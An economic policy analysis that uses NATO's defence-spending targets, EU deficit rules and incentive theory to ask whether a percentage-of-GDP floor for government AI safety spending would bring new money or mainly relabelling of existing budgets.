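Suppose a country with a GDP of €2,000 billion has a spending floor for AI safety of 0.1% of GDP, or €2 billion, and already spends €0.3 billion. The gap is €1.7 billion. With k = 0.5, the ministry relabels €1.6 billion and adds €0.1 billion. With k = 2, it relabels €0.4 billion and adds €1.3 billion. It reports €2 billion in both cases. The next table shows how the split changes with the height of the floor, in billions of euros.

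| Floor, % of GDP | Gap | Easy relabelling (k = 0.5): relabelled / new | Hard relabelling (k = 2): relabelled / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.7 / 0 | 0.4 / 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 1.6 / 2.1 | 0.4 / 3.3 |

Governments use up the easy relabelling before they spend new money. In the country where relabelling is easy, a floor of 0.05% produces no new money and a floor of 0.1% produces almost none. Raising the floor from 0.1% to 0.2% then adds 2 billion, all of it new spending. Someone who studied this country under the 0.1% floor would find that 94% of the reported increase was relabelled and might conclude that floors don't work, even though the next billion would have been entirely new. Starting with a low floor is therefore a poor way to test whether a higher one would work.

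The split is this sharp because the model holds the cost of new money at 0.8 however much the ministry spends. In practice, the tenth cut to other programmes hurts more than the first. If the cost of another billion of new money rose by 0.5 with each billion, the move from 0.1% to 0.2% in the easy country would produce about 1 billion of new money instead of 2 billion, and the ministry would cover the other half by relabelling existing spending.

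A higher floor may also come with a looser definition of what counts, because governments negotiate the two together and those that dislike the number can ask for a longer list in return. NATO's 5% target, for example, includes 1.5% for an open-ended set of purposes. In the model, a looser definition lowers k just as the floor rises. For the easy country, a k of 0.2 would raise the amount worth relabelling to 4 billion, and the country would close its whole gap under the 0.2% floor by relabelling.

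### A precedent in Europe's deficit rules

Economists have studied a similar model for the European Union, whose rules limit a government's annual deficit to 3% of GDP. *Good, Bad or Ugly?* (Milesi-Ferretti, 2000), an International Monetary Fund paper, models rules that apply to a government's "measured" accounts, which can differ from the true ones. The government can adjust its real budget or its bookkeeping, and the chance of detecting a bookkeeping adjustment depends on the size of the adjustment and on how transparent the budget is.

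Von Hagen and Wolff (2006) tested the prediction in *What do deficits tell us about debt?* A government's debt should grow each year by the size of its deficit. Any gap between debt growth and the deficit, called the stock-flow adjustment, can have innocent causes such as exchange rates and the timing of payments, but these gaps should roughly cancel out over the years. In many countries they did not. By 2003, Greece's debt was 43 percentage points of GDP higher than its recorded deficits explained, and Germany's was 15 points higher. One way to keep spending out of the deficit was to put public money into a state-owned company and record it as an investment, which raises the debt but not the deficit.

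Some of these gaps are harmless. Finland's was 64 points, but Finland had used budget surpluses to buy assets. Von Hagen and Wolff therefore checked whether purchases of financial assets explained the adjustments in nine countries and found only a weak and statistically insignificant link. The adjustments became systematically related to deficits once the fiscal rules took effect, most strongly where governments wanted deficits above the limit and when recessions made real cuts harder. These rules cap deficits, so governments gain by understating them, whereas a ministry under a spending floor would gain by overstating its spending. Otherwise the behaviour matches the ministry model's prediction of more creative accounting where real compliance is harder.

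Von Hagen and Wolff infer from the same model that the best rule is probably stricter when governments can manipulate their accounts than when they can't. The same argument can be made for a higher spending floor. Milesi-Ferretti's model also gives a reason not to remove every loophole, because beyond some point greater transparency makes a strict rule too rigid in a recession. For a floor, the matching risk is that a strict audit can cause hasty spending.

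### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds in its popular form that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) reports that in 1970 he and Andrew Crockett found what looked like quite a stable relationship between the money supply and the economy in Britain. From the trouble that followed, he concluded that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Becker's tight correlation between what NATO members spend and the equipment they get is a regularity of this kind, and it could weaken if governments began to choose their spending for its effect on the percentage.

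Authorities often want to show that their targets are met, so they may tolerate manipulation, according to *goodharts law* (2018), a blog repost of what appears to be Goodhart's own account. In the ministry model, k is therefore partly controlled by people who would be embarrassed by a high value. NATO's headquarters publishes the figures that show whether the 5% pledge is working, and it has little to gain from rejecting doubtful items that a member counts.

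Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways a measure can fail. Relabelling is an example of adversarial failure, in which someone whose goals differ from the regulator's manipulates the measure. In extremal failure, which involves no dishonesty, a relationship that held over the observed range breaks down outside it. If a country that has always spent €20 million a year on AI safety research suddenly has to spend €2 billion, it may not find enough people who can do the work, even though the first €20 million was very well spent. A higher floor reduces the relabelled share of the money but makes extremal failure worse.

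In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom examine how strongly to reward a result that covers only part of a job. Their main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but curiosity and creative thinking badly, so teachers who earn more for higher scores will spend more time on basic skills and less on the others, and some will cheat. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to a state test.

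Their formula for the best reward has a simple core. Leaving aside a correction for inaccurate measurement, which only makes the reward smaller, it is

reward = B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work each measured unit displaces. If a measured unit is worth 1, an unmeasured unit is worth 2, and each measured unit displaces half an unmeasured one, the best reward for measured work is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, even though that work is useful. In the extreme case where the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage with no incentive pay is best.

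A spending floor measures how much money officials move into the right category. It doesn't measure how well they choose good projects, stop bad ones or persuade AI companies to adopt what the researchers find. A small team of officials that spends the autumn certifying budget lines has less time for this unmeasured work. Under a pessimistic value of d, a floor could make a well-run programme worse.

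But the same formula shows when a crude measure is better than none. If each measured unit displaces only a fifth of an unmeasured one, the reward should be 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, weaker than if only money mattered but well above zero. The value of d can also be negative, because a ministry with a larger budget can hire people who know how to judge research, which can make the unmeasured work easier. The reward should then be higher than the measured work alone would justify. This seems more likely where a government now spends almost nothing, since it has no careful programme to disrupt. Manheim and Garrabrant make a related point about tests. Coaching pupils makes their scores a worse guide to learning, but it doesn't follow that they learn less than they would have without the tests.

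Holmstrom and Milgrom add in a footnote that if people can waste effort manipulating the measure, the reward should balance that waste against the genuine work it brings. This seems to conflict with von Hagen and Wolff's case for a stricter rule. The ministry model suggests how both can be right, because the height of a floor and the penalty for missing it have different effects. Suppose a country that falls short incurs a penalty, in money or embarrassment, of p for each missing billion. If p is below 0.8, the ministry relabels p/k billion, adds no new money and accepts the remaining shortfall. With easy relabelling (k = 0.5) and p = 0.4, it relabels 0.8 billion and misses the 0.1% floor by 0.9 billion. Raising p to 0.7 yields another 0.6 billion of relabelling and still no new money. Once p passes 0.8, the ministry fills the whole gap, and only then does a higher floor increase real spending.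 On this account, a high floor with a weak penalty, which is roughly what NATO has, will get new money mainly from governments that wanted to spend it anyway or have a particular reason to fear Washington's displeasure.

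## Statistical studies of NATO: who free-rides, and whether the pledge raised spending

Economists can test two of the theory's predictions against NATO's budgets. They have been testing the first, that small allies leave the spending to large ones, since the 1960s. The second is that a target without a penalty does little to raise spending by governments that didn't already want to spend more. The main evidence on this prediction is the 2014 Wales pledge, which is hard to interpret because Russia annexed Crimea six months before the leaders agreed to it.

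### Whether smaller allies free-ride

Olson and Zeckhauser supported their theory by ranking NATO's members by the size of their economies and by the share of income they spent on defence. They found a correlation of 0.49 between the rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Sandler and a colleague later put the figure at 0.32 for 1960 and only 0.10 for 1975. Plümper and Neumayer, in *Free-Riding in Alliances*, cite these numbers and argue that none of them is evidence for or against free-riding. The United States has troops in 150 countries and owns most of the world's aircraft carriers, while Denmark has no strategic interests beyond the North Atlantic and north-west Europe, so the United States would spend a larger share of its income than Denmark even if NATO didn't exist.

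Plümper and Neumayer therefore compared how fast military budgets grew rather than how large they were. A country with global interests needs a bigger army, but it doesn't need to increase its budget faster than everyone else year after year. For each of 12 allies of the United States, they estimated how much military spending grew from 1956 to 1988 for each 1% of growth in American spending. They also estimated how much it grew for each 1% of growth in Soviet spending, in years when Soviet spending grew faster than American. They held constant the ally's economic growth, its involvement in wars and a few other influences. The two estimates would add up to 1 for an ally that fully matched either superpower, and Plümper and Neumayer call any ally with a lower total a free-rider.

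| Ally | Response to US growth | Response to Soviet growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Greece | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Netherlands | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Canada | 0.12 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| Belgium | −0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Turkey | −0.40 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
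| France | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Britain | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

By this test, 11 of the 12 allies were free-riders. Portugal, the exception, was a dictatorship for most of the period, and also counts as a free-rider if the estimate covers only its democratic years. West Germany is a doubtful case, because its total rises above 1 when Plümper and Neumayer leave out the Vietnam War years.

Free-riding did not depend on size. Britain and France, two of the largest economies, are at the bottom of the table, and the correlation between an ally's GDP and its degree of free-riding is 0.10. Location mattered more. Excluding Portugal, allies that bordered the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet-led alliance) or lay within 150 miles of it by sea free-rode less, with a correlation of −0.72. Free-riding also rose with the distance from an ally's capital to Moscow. Turkey doesn't fit the pattern, because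 it bordered the Soviet Union and still has a negative total.

Twelve countries are few for a test of size, though, and a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6 could easily have produced the 0.10. The threshold of 1 is also demanding, since it counts an ally as a free-rider if it raises its budget by 6% when the United States raises its own by 10%. The first column of the table is closer to Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction that allies cut back when the largest member spends more. Eight of the 12 responses are negative, but only those of the Netherlands, Belgium, France and Turkey are clearly different from zero. Britain's low total may partly reflect the end of its empire rather than reliance on the United States. Plümper and Neumayer tried to allow for such changes by giving each country its own trend, but Britain's total stayed below zero.

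Joshua Alley (2021) tested the theory on alliances in general. According to Poli Sci Data's summary of the study, *Free-Riding in Alliances?*, Alley compared changes in military spending among members with small and large shares of their alliance's GDP, using 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, and found little evidence that members with small shares free-ride. Statecraft Lab (2021), the University of Virginia group where Alley was a research associate, suggests this may be because security is not much of a public good in most alliances or because allies bargain over who pays.

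### How allies respond to each other

Other economists estimate how each ally responds to all the others, and not only to the superpowers. In what they call a spatial model, an ally's budget depends in part on a weighted sum of the other allies' budgets:

one ally's spending = ρ × (weighted sum of the other allies' spending) + effects of its own income, population and so on

The weights are larger for allies that matter more to the country, for example because they are nearby. If ρ is negative, a country spends less when its allies spend more.

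Justin George and Todd Sandler have repeatedly found a negative ρ for NATO. Their *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels* (2024) splits the budgets of 1991–2022 into equipment, personnel, infrastructure, and operations and maintenance. They tried four ways of setting the weights: membership alone, shared borders, distance, and ability to project power abroad. Free-riding was strongest in equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, and then personnel. This may be because a neighbour's fighter jets can protect a country but the neighbour's spending on salaries can't, and because spending on salaries is also popular at home. If so, the guideline of spending 20% of the defence budget on major equipment targeted the spending that governments were most tempted to leave to others.

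A defence budget mostly repeats last year's, because governments cannot quickly shrink an army or build a warship. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, therefore added the previous year's spending to the model, using data on 27 allies. They found that when all the others spend 1% more, an ally cuts its own budget by 0.016% in the same year, about a third of the 0.046% found in a model without last year's spending. These small yearly cuts add up to a reduction of between 0.21% and 0.31% after 15 years. The main findings held when they left out the United States or added Russian military spending.

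Even this larger response is well short of the full offset in the simplest version of the theory, in which one country cuts a billion when another adds a billion. If every other ally raised its spending by half, as in a move from 2% to 3% of GDP, these estimates imply that the remaining ally would spend 8–12% less than it otherwise would. That is a rough guide, because it extrapolates far beyond the 1% change that the estimates describe. Still, cuts by countries outside a floor would offset less than half of the money it brought in.

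*The Green Peace Dividend* (2024), a study of military spending and carbon emissions, has a side result that points against free-riding. It uses data from 1970 onwards on the countries that belonged to NATO in 1982. When American military spending rose by one percentage point of GDP, these allies raised their own by 0.1–0.2 points over the next four years, after which the effect faded.

### Why the studies disagree

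Researchers disagree partly because they define free-riding differently. Suppose the United States raises its defence budget by 10% and Belgium raises its own by 3%. Plümper and Neumayer would count Belgium as a free-rider because it fell so far behind. George and Sandler would not, because Belgium didn't cut anything. Alley would ask whether small allies lagged further behind than large ones. So an ally that raises spending by 0.1–0.2 points for each American point is free-riding by Plümper and Neumayer's definition and doing the opposite by George and Sandler's.

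Shared threats also make the estimates hard to interpret. When Moscow looks more dangerous, the United States and its allies all spend more, which can hide the cuts that each would otherwise have made in response to the others' spending. Researchers can control for the threat, but they usually have to measure it by Russian or Soviet military spending, which is a poor guide to how worried a government in Lisbon or Oslo was.

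The alliances also differ. NATO is an unusually close alliance, with a common command and American troops stationed in member countries. Many of Alley's 204 alliances were looser, and allies that cannot easily reach each other's territory have less protection to free-ride on. There could be little free-riding across all 204 alliances and still be a good deal of it in NATO.

In E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?*, Alley and the political scientist Brian Blankenship argue that bargaining explains much of the rest. A powerful ally can get more out of a weaker one that fears being left alone. West Germany hosted about 250,000 American troops and, by the simple theory, should have relied on them, but it became one of NATO's highest spenders because it bordered the Warsaw Pact and American officials threatened to withdraw. In the 1970s, Washington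 also had much more success in pressing South Korea than Japan, which had an economy 25 times larger and hosted as many American troops but was separated from its potential enemies by sea. Sometimes the stronger ally doesn't press for more spending, because an ally that can defend itself is freer to go its own way, or because the stronger ally tolerates low spending in exchange for military bases or a trade agreement.

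This fits Plümper and Neumayer's result that allies near the Warsaw Pact free-rode less, and it means fear predicts spending better than size does. Governments that want an AI floor would find it hard to bargain this way over safety research. The United States can threaten to take its troops out of Germany, but once a laboratory has published a safety method, countries that paid nothing can keep using it.

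### Whether the Wales pledge raised spending

Most members had ignored the defence ministers' 2006 guideline, and the leaders' pledge didn't look much more effective at first. *The Wales Pledge Revisited*, an analysis of 2015 budgets, found that the pledge had little effect on the big European spenders, Britain, France and Germany. Most of the countries spending more were small, such as Latvia, Lithuania and Norway. But the leaders signed the pledge in September 2014, when many governments had probably settled much of their 2015 budgets, so this was an early test.

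The strongest evidence in the pledge's favour comes from *Pledge and Forget?* (Becker, 2024), which used data on the defence spending of NATO and EU members, broken down into categories such as equipment and personnel, to compare two pairs of Nordic countries. Denmark and Norway were in NATO and signed the pledge. Finland and Sweden faced a similar threat from Russia but were outside the alliance at the time and did not sign. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second pair's spending from the change in the first pair's. For example, if Denmark and Norway had raised their defence spending by 0.4 percentage points of GDP and Finland and Sweden by 0.1, the estimated effect of the pledge would be 0.3 points.

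Becker concludes that the pledge led allies to spend more, particularly on equipment. Becker, Lute and Webster (2024) write in *The Time for Europe to Step Up Is Now* that Denmark and Norway raised spending "much more significantly and rapidly" after 2014 than their Nordic neighbours.

The comparison gives good reason to doubt that Russia's annexation of Crimea was the only cause, because Finland, which has a long land border with Russia, should then have responded at least as strongly as Denmark, which has none. But it doesn't separate the effect of the pledge from the other effects of NATO membership. After 2014 the alliance also gave Denmark and Norway new military tasks, which cost money, and Washington could press its allies to spend more in ways it couldn't press Finland or Sweden.

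The comparison also covers only four countries, so anything peculiar to one of them can affect the result a great deal. If Norway had planned a large purchase of aircraft before 2014 and paid for it afterwards, the purchase would look like an effect of the pledge. If Finland had kept up its territorial defence when others cut theirs, it would have had less to make up after Russia annexed Crimea, and its slower spending growth would make the pledge look more effective than it was. The comparison can't be repeated for later years, because Finland and Sweden are now NATO members.

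Becker and Lute also have a stake in the answer. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute interview, Lute said they were both "sort of present at the creation" of the pledge, at the American mission to NATO, so they know first-hand how hard the negotiation was. With Webster, they report that reluctant governments had what a NATO official called "temper tantrums" before giving in, and they ask why anyone would fight so hard over words they meant to ignore. This is a fair point, but a government might also fight over a promise it expected to break, because breaking it would be embarrassing.

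According to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), European allies and Canada raised their spending by 33% in real terms between 2014 and 2022, or about 3.6% a year. If their budgets would otherwise have stayed flat, the pledge added at most that much, and Russia's annexation of Crimea presumably accounts for some of the increase. If budgets would have kept falling, the pledge's effect could be larger. Between 2022 and 2025, their spending rose another 54%, or about 15.5% a year. The target was still 2% for most of that time, although the leaders had toughened its wording at Vilnius in 2023, so the fourfold increase in the growth rate was due much more to the war than to the target.

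Haesebrouck (2022) reached a similar conclusion about the first five years after Wales, when some allies moved quickly towards 2% while others barely moved or cut their budgets. The Russian threat was the most important incentive to spend more, and tight public finances held some allies back.

The effect of American pressure is harder to assess. Becker thinks harsh words from Washington do little. Becker and colleagues point out that spending under Donald Trump's first presidency at best continued a trend that began after the Wales summit, and that the average share going to equipment fell between 2019 and 2020. They also argue that insults made it harder for leaders such as Angela Merkel to win over their parliaments. But public scolding isn't the same as a believable threat to leave, which Alley and Blankenship think moved West Germany and South Korea. The first Trump presidency is therefore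 weak evidence of what happens when allies expect American troops to go.

### Who signed and who complied

NATO members differed in how much they stood to gain from the pledge and how much it would cost them. In *Setting targets*, Becker, Poast and Haesebrouck (2025) borrow a framework that political scientists use for environmental treaties. Its two main factors are a country's vulnerability to the problem and its abatement cost, which in a pollution treaty is the cost of cutting emissions. For NATO, the abatement cost is the extra spending a government needs to reach the 2% target. A country that spent 1.8% of GDP on defence in 2014 needed another 0.2 points, while one that spent 0.9% needed another 1.1 points.

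The three researchers interviewed participants in the negotiations and built a dataset of spending, vulnerability and abatement costs. According to the University of Bergen's *CNA applied in Peace Research*, they combined regression with coincidence analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that occur together with an outcome. Vulnerability and abatement cost both affected the order in which governments agreed to the pledge and how far they later complied.

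This evidence shows which governments keep such promises more clearly than it shows whether the promise changed what they did. The governments with the most to fear from Russia and the least to spend to reach the target were also the most likely to raise their budgets without a pledge. An agreement can therefore have excellent compliance and still bring in little new money. Higher spending by governments that felt safe and were far from the target would be better evidence of an effect, but those governments were the slowest to raise their budgets.

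Almost every government now spends close to nothing on AI safety, so unlike NATO members, they would all have a similar gap to close under a floor set as a share of GDP. A floor of 0.1% of GDP would also be much smaller than NATO's 2%, which should make it easier to accept. But the NATO countries that raised spending the most had a visible enemy nearby, and no government has yet had a shock from AI comparable to the invasion of Ukraine.

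### The cluster just above 2%

The number of NATO members meeting the spending target rose slowly for eight years and then very fast. The table leaves out Iceland, which has no armed forces. The first three rows come from CSIS and the last two from *Defence Spending* (2026) by ICDS, an Estonian think tank.

| Year | Allies at 2% or more | Allies with armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 27 |
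| 2022 | 7 | 29 |
| 2025, as first reported | 31 | 31 |
| 2025, after revision | 28 | 31 |
| 2026, estimate | 30 | 31 |

Großwald's *All 32 NATO Members Meet 2% of GDP Defence-Spending Threshold* reported that every member met the threshold for 2025, according to Secretary General Mark Rutte's annual report of 26 March 2026. By July NATO had replaced the members' plans with figures for actual spending, which moved Czechia, Slovenia and Albania below 2%. Of the 28 members still meeting the threshold, 12 were only just above it. ICDS expects another 10 to be only slightly above it in 2026.

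Economists call such a pile-up at a threshold bunching. Without a target, about as many countries should spend slightly less than 2% of GDP on defence as spend slightly more. In 2025, 12 countries were slightly above 2%, and only Czechia, at 1.86%, was slightly below. If each of these 13 countries had been equally likely to land on either side, the chance of at least 12 landing above would have been about 1 in 600. The calculation is crude, since "slightly" is a matter of judgement and governments watch each other. But the cluster is hard to explain unless finance ministries were aiming for 2%.

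Countries could have reached 2% in several ways. Imagine a country with a GDP of €500 billion that is on course to spend €9.3 billion on defence, or 1.86%. To report another €0.7 billion, the government could recruit soldiers and buy ammunition. It could also count a border guard that it already pays for, if the unit meets NATO's definition. Or it could pay in December for aircraft due in January, which reduces next year's spending by the same amount. In each case the statistics show €10 billion, or exactly 2%. Only the first option is additional spending, and only to the extent that the government would not have spent the money anyway because of Russia.

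The cluster may even include governments that would have spent more without a target, if 2% seemed a respectable level to stop at. NATO's leaders seem to have worried about this, because at Vilnius they called the guideline "a floor not a ceiling".

For the alliance as a whole, relabelling can't explain most of the growth. CSIS calculates that the average member's share of defence spending on equipment rose from 13% in 2014 to nearly 32% in 2025, while the share going to personnel fell from almost 60% to 35%. Counting border guards and pensions as defence would have raised the personnel share and lowered the equipment share. Germany alone spent over $40 billion more in 2025 than in 2022, after inflation. But these figures cover averages and large countries, and a member that stopped at 2.01% could still have relabelled its last few hundred million.

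Becker and colleagues reject the charge of accounting tricks because NATO's figures match those that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compiles separately. The two sets agree closely in every decade, and the main exceptions are Greece, Turkey and Portugal. The match makes it unlikely that governments report large sums to NATO that nobody else can find. It is much weaker evidence that the spending is additional, because a government can openly move an existing border guard into its defence budget, and both sets of figures can then include it. Governments also don't always want to look like big spenders. In 2016 Italian officials said they would leave some new warships out of the equipment spending they reported to NATO, because the Italian public would object to buying them during budget cuts.

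## What NATO members have counted towards their targets

NATO has an agreed definition for the 3.5% core guideline and sometimes rejects spending that members report under it. The 1.5% resilience guideline has no accounting definition, and members have reached it much faster.

### What counts as core defence

Each member's defence ministry reports its current and planned spending to NATO, following an agreed definition (NATO, 2025). Pensions are the largest example of how broad that definition is. Italy and Belgium spend nearly 20% of their annual military budgets on them, according to The Economist's *Dodgy defence maths conquers in Europe* (2025). For a country that reports spending 2% of GDP on defence, that share would be about 0.4% of GDP.

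The definition also covers peacekeeping and humanitarian missions, whichever ministry pays for them, and the destruction of old weapons. When soldiers and civilians share an airfield, weather service or navigation aids, a government may count the military part if it can account for or estimate it. Estimates leave room for judgement. If a shared runway costs €100 million to rebuild, a ministry might count €30 million based on the number of flights, or €60 million based on the weight of the aircraft.

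Other rules are strict. Payments by regions and cities don't count, and neither do payments for war damage. When one ally gives another military aid, only the donor may count it. For aid to countries outside the alliance, NATO's published definition includes contributions to approved trust funds but not direct military aid. Yet in the 2025 Hague declaration, the allies agreed to count direct contributions to Ukraine's defence towards their spending. The two texts are hard to reconcile, and donors would naturally prefer the declaration, which lets them count more aid.

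The percentages would not be fully comparable even if every member applied NATO's definition perfectly. ISDP's *Bang for the Buck* (2026), a brief from a Stockholm think tank, points out that the United States pays for many military costs through its departments for veterans, energy and homeland security, and that NATO's figures leave out some of this spending. In Europe, public health services and national pension schemes cover part of the cost of soldiers. NATO's rules correct for part of the difference, which according to the brief is smaller than people often assume.

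NATO warns that its figures may "diverge considerably" from those in national budgets. It can also count less spending than a member reports, as the Czech government found in 2026.

### Czechia's disputed spending

In March 2026, the party of Andrej Babiš, who had become Czech prime minister in December 2025, pushed a revised budget through parliament. It gave the defence ministry 154.8 billion crowns (about $7.3 billion), or 1.73% of GDP, which was less than the previous government had proposed. The government put its total defence spending at nearly 2.1% of GDP, but the country's fiscal watchdog warned that this included road projects and other items that might not meet NATO's criteria, Hovet reported for Reuters. Babiš said the money was needed for other things, such as health care, and that the country would still meet its 2% commitment. President Petr Pavel, a former NATO official, called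 the stagnation in defence spending unjustifiable. Matthew Whitaker, the US ambassador to NATO, reacted to the budget by writing that all allies "must pull their weight".

NATO did not accept the government's total. In a video reported in Radio Prague International's *Czechia set to miss NATO’s 2% defense spending target*, Babiš said that his country had reported 2.01% of GDP for 2025 and NATO had recognised 1.85%. For 2026, the government was reporting 2.06% and NATO's figure was 1.78%. He said his government would negotiate with the alliance over the difference.

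The gap for 2026 is more informative than the gap for 2025, part of which could be money that the ministries planned to spend and didn't. Both figures for 2026 are forecasts, so unspent money can't explain that gap, and NATO and Prague must have disagreed about what to count or about GDP. GDP can't be the main reason, because NATO would have had to expect a Czech economy 16% larger than Prague did. The disputed 0.28% of GDP is worth about 25 billion crowns.

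Prague's 2.06% includes about 30 billion crowns from other ministries, outside the defence ministry's budget. If NATO recognised everything in the defence ministry's budget, the same figures imply that it accepted only about 4 or 5 billion of the 30 billion.

Babiš's account of 2025 also helped him politically, because it meant that his predecessors had missed the target too. Former prime minister Petr Fiala insisted that the country had met it, and his defence minister, Jana Černochová, said Babiš was lying. Both sides had a real figure to cite, and Fiala's was the 2.01% that his government had planned and reported.

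At the Ankara summit in July, Czech Prime Minister Babiš promised another 36 billion crowns for defence in 2027, about 0.4% of GDP. *Prime Minister Babiš at the NATO Summit* (Government of the Czech Republic, 2026) quotes him as saying that this should take the country to 2% "for the first time", although NATO's annual report had put it at 2.07% for 2024. If NATO counts all of it as defence spending, Czechia will pass 2% in 2027 even with 9% nominal GDP growth.

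The promised money is not yet in a budget, and Babiš faced public criticism from his own president and from Washington as well as pressure from NATO's accounting. Still, events followed the order a supporter of spending floors would hope for. The government tried to fill the gap with roads, NATO rejected most of what it had added, and the government then promised new money. The case is also a counterexample to the idea that NATO officials gain too little from rejecting doubtful items to bother doing so.

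### Three members drop below 2%

The headline in March 2026 was that every NATO ally had met the 2% target for 2025. *European NATO defense spending rose by almost 20% in 2025* (Hallam, 2026) listed ten countries that had filed figures between 2.00% and 2.05%. Albania, Belgium, Canada, Portugal and Spain were at exactly 2.00%. NATO did not revise the figures until July, when three of the ten fell below 2%.

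| Ally | 2024, % of GDP | 2025, as reported in March 2026 | 2025, as revised in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 2.07 | 2.01 | 1.86 |
| Slovenia | 1.34 | 2.04 | 1.57 |
| Albania | 1.35 | 2.00 | 1.48 |

The first two columns of figures come from NATO's annual report and the last from ICDS, whose 1.86% for Czechia is slightly above the figure Babiš gave. Slovenia and Albania did spend more than in 2024, but Slovenia's spending as a share of GDP rose about a third as much as it had reported, and Albania's about a fifth as much. The March headline therefore matched what governments had told NATO, but it was wrong about what three of them had spent.

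ICDS's estimate that 30 allies will reach 2% in 2026 also needs a caveat. ICDS expects only Slovenia to fall short but says Czechia could too, and NATO's figure for Czechia is already below 2%, at 1.78%.

The defence intelligence company Janes had counted far more members below the target in June 2025. Janes's *NATO leaders agree to invest 5% of GDP on defence and security* (2025) applied one definition to all members and found that 11 of the 32, leaving out Iceland, had authorised less than 2% of GDP for that year, with an average of 1.5%. The difference between Janes's 11 and NATO's three doesn't measure relabelling alone, because Janes counted what governments had authorised by mid-year and would have missed any money they added later. But its count does show how many governments were well short of 2% halfway through a year for which they all reported reaching it.

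### Coast guards, pensions and "other" spending

Governments short of 2% in 2025 had several ways to close the gap on paper. NATO's annual report divides each member's spending into equipment, personnel, infrastructure and "other", which is mostly operations and maintenance but also includes money that a government has not assigned to any category. The next table multiplies these shares by each year's total to show where the reported increase went in six members that jumped to about 2% in a single year. The small remainder in each row went to infrastructure.

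| Ally | % of GDP, 2024 to 2025 | Reported rise | To equipment | To personnel | To "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1.42 to 2.00 | €10.9 billion | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Canada | 1.43 to 2.00 | C$19.6 billion | 22% | 25% | 46% |
| Italy | 1.52 to 2.01 | €11.9 billion | 24% | 35% | 38% |
| Belgium | 1.27 to 2.00 | €4.9 billion | 10% | 6% | 83% |
| Slovenia | 1.34 to 2.04 | €0.5 billion | 19% | 10% | 71% |
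| Albania | 1.35 to 2.00 | 19.1 billion leks | 13% | 5% | 69% |

A large share for "other" does not prove relabelling, because the category includes fuel, repairs and training, and a government can spend more on these within months, whereas a frigate takes years. But governments are also likely to put planned spending there before they have decided what to buy. Slovenia and Albania, which put about 70% of their reported increases into this category, later had to reverse 67% and 80% of the rise in their defence spending as a share of GDP. Belgium put an even larger share of its increase there, but its spending stayed above 2% of GDP after the revision. Spain, the most vocal opponent of the 5% target, reported the clearest shift towards equipment.

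Canada moved its coast guard, a civilian agency, from the fisheries ministry to the defence ministry in 2025. Under NATO's definition, only the militarily trained and deployable part of a coast guard counts, so the transfer by itself should have added little. NATO's tables don't break spending down by agency, so the amount Canada counted is unclear. It can't have been most of the C$19.6 billion, because the coast guard's whole budget is a fraction of that. Canada also doesn't seem to have started counting coast guard crews as soldiers, since its reported number of military personnel barely changed, from 70,600 to 70,900.

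In April 2025, hours before Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni visited Donald Trump, Italy's finance minister announced that the country would spend 2% of GDP on defence that year. By July, the government had still not explained how, according to Defense News, whose sources said that Italy might reclassify parts of the coast guard's work as defence. Another candidate was the Guardia di Finanza, the Italian tax police, which by law comes under military command in wartime. NATO's tables don't mention either force, but they show Italy's military personnel rising from 173,400 in 2024 to 193,700 in 2025, after staying between about 169,000 and 178,000 since 2015. Recruitment could explain the sudden gain of 20,000, but so could a decision to count people who already worked for the state.

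Another explanation, from Brookings' *Europe’s difficult trade-off between military and welfare spending*, is that Italy reached 2% mainly by adding military pensions after sudden changes in its accounting in May 2025. NATO's later tables only partly support this. They record pensions under personnel, which accounts for 35% of Italy's reported increase, so pensions can't explain more than about a third of the rise unless Italy cut other personnel costs sharply. Another 24% of the increase was equipment spending, which is harder to relabel.

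NATO's definition allows countries to count pensions, so adding them wasn't cheating. If Italy had left some out, its earlier figures were too low by NATO's rules, and including them made the series more accurate but added nothing to the country's defence. Fenella McGerty, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, told The Economist that the higher target might lead countries to check whether they are including everything the definition allows. Each item can be added only once, so a country that counted its pensions and coast guard to reach 2% will have fewer items left to add on the way to 3.5%.

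Governments can also change their own definitions of defence spending, though these don't bind NATO. Army Technology criticised Britain for including the funding of its intelligence agencies in its definition. Such changes may impress voters by raising the national total, even if NATO's figure stays the same.

### The guideline that 17 allies already meet

NATO expected 17 allies to meet the 1.5% guideline for resilience spending in 2026, nine years early, but only five to meet the 3.5% guideline for core spending. Members had reported their resilience spending for the first time at the Ankara summit, but ICDS notes that NATO's official figures do not include progress on this part of the target. Outsiders can therefore use NATO's tables to examine Slovenia's core spending by category, but not any member's resilience spending.

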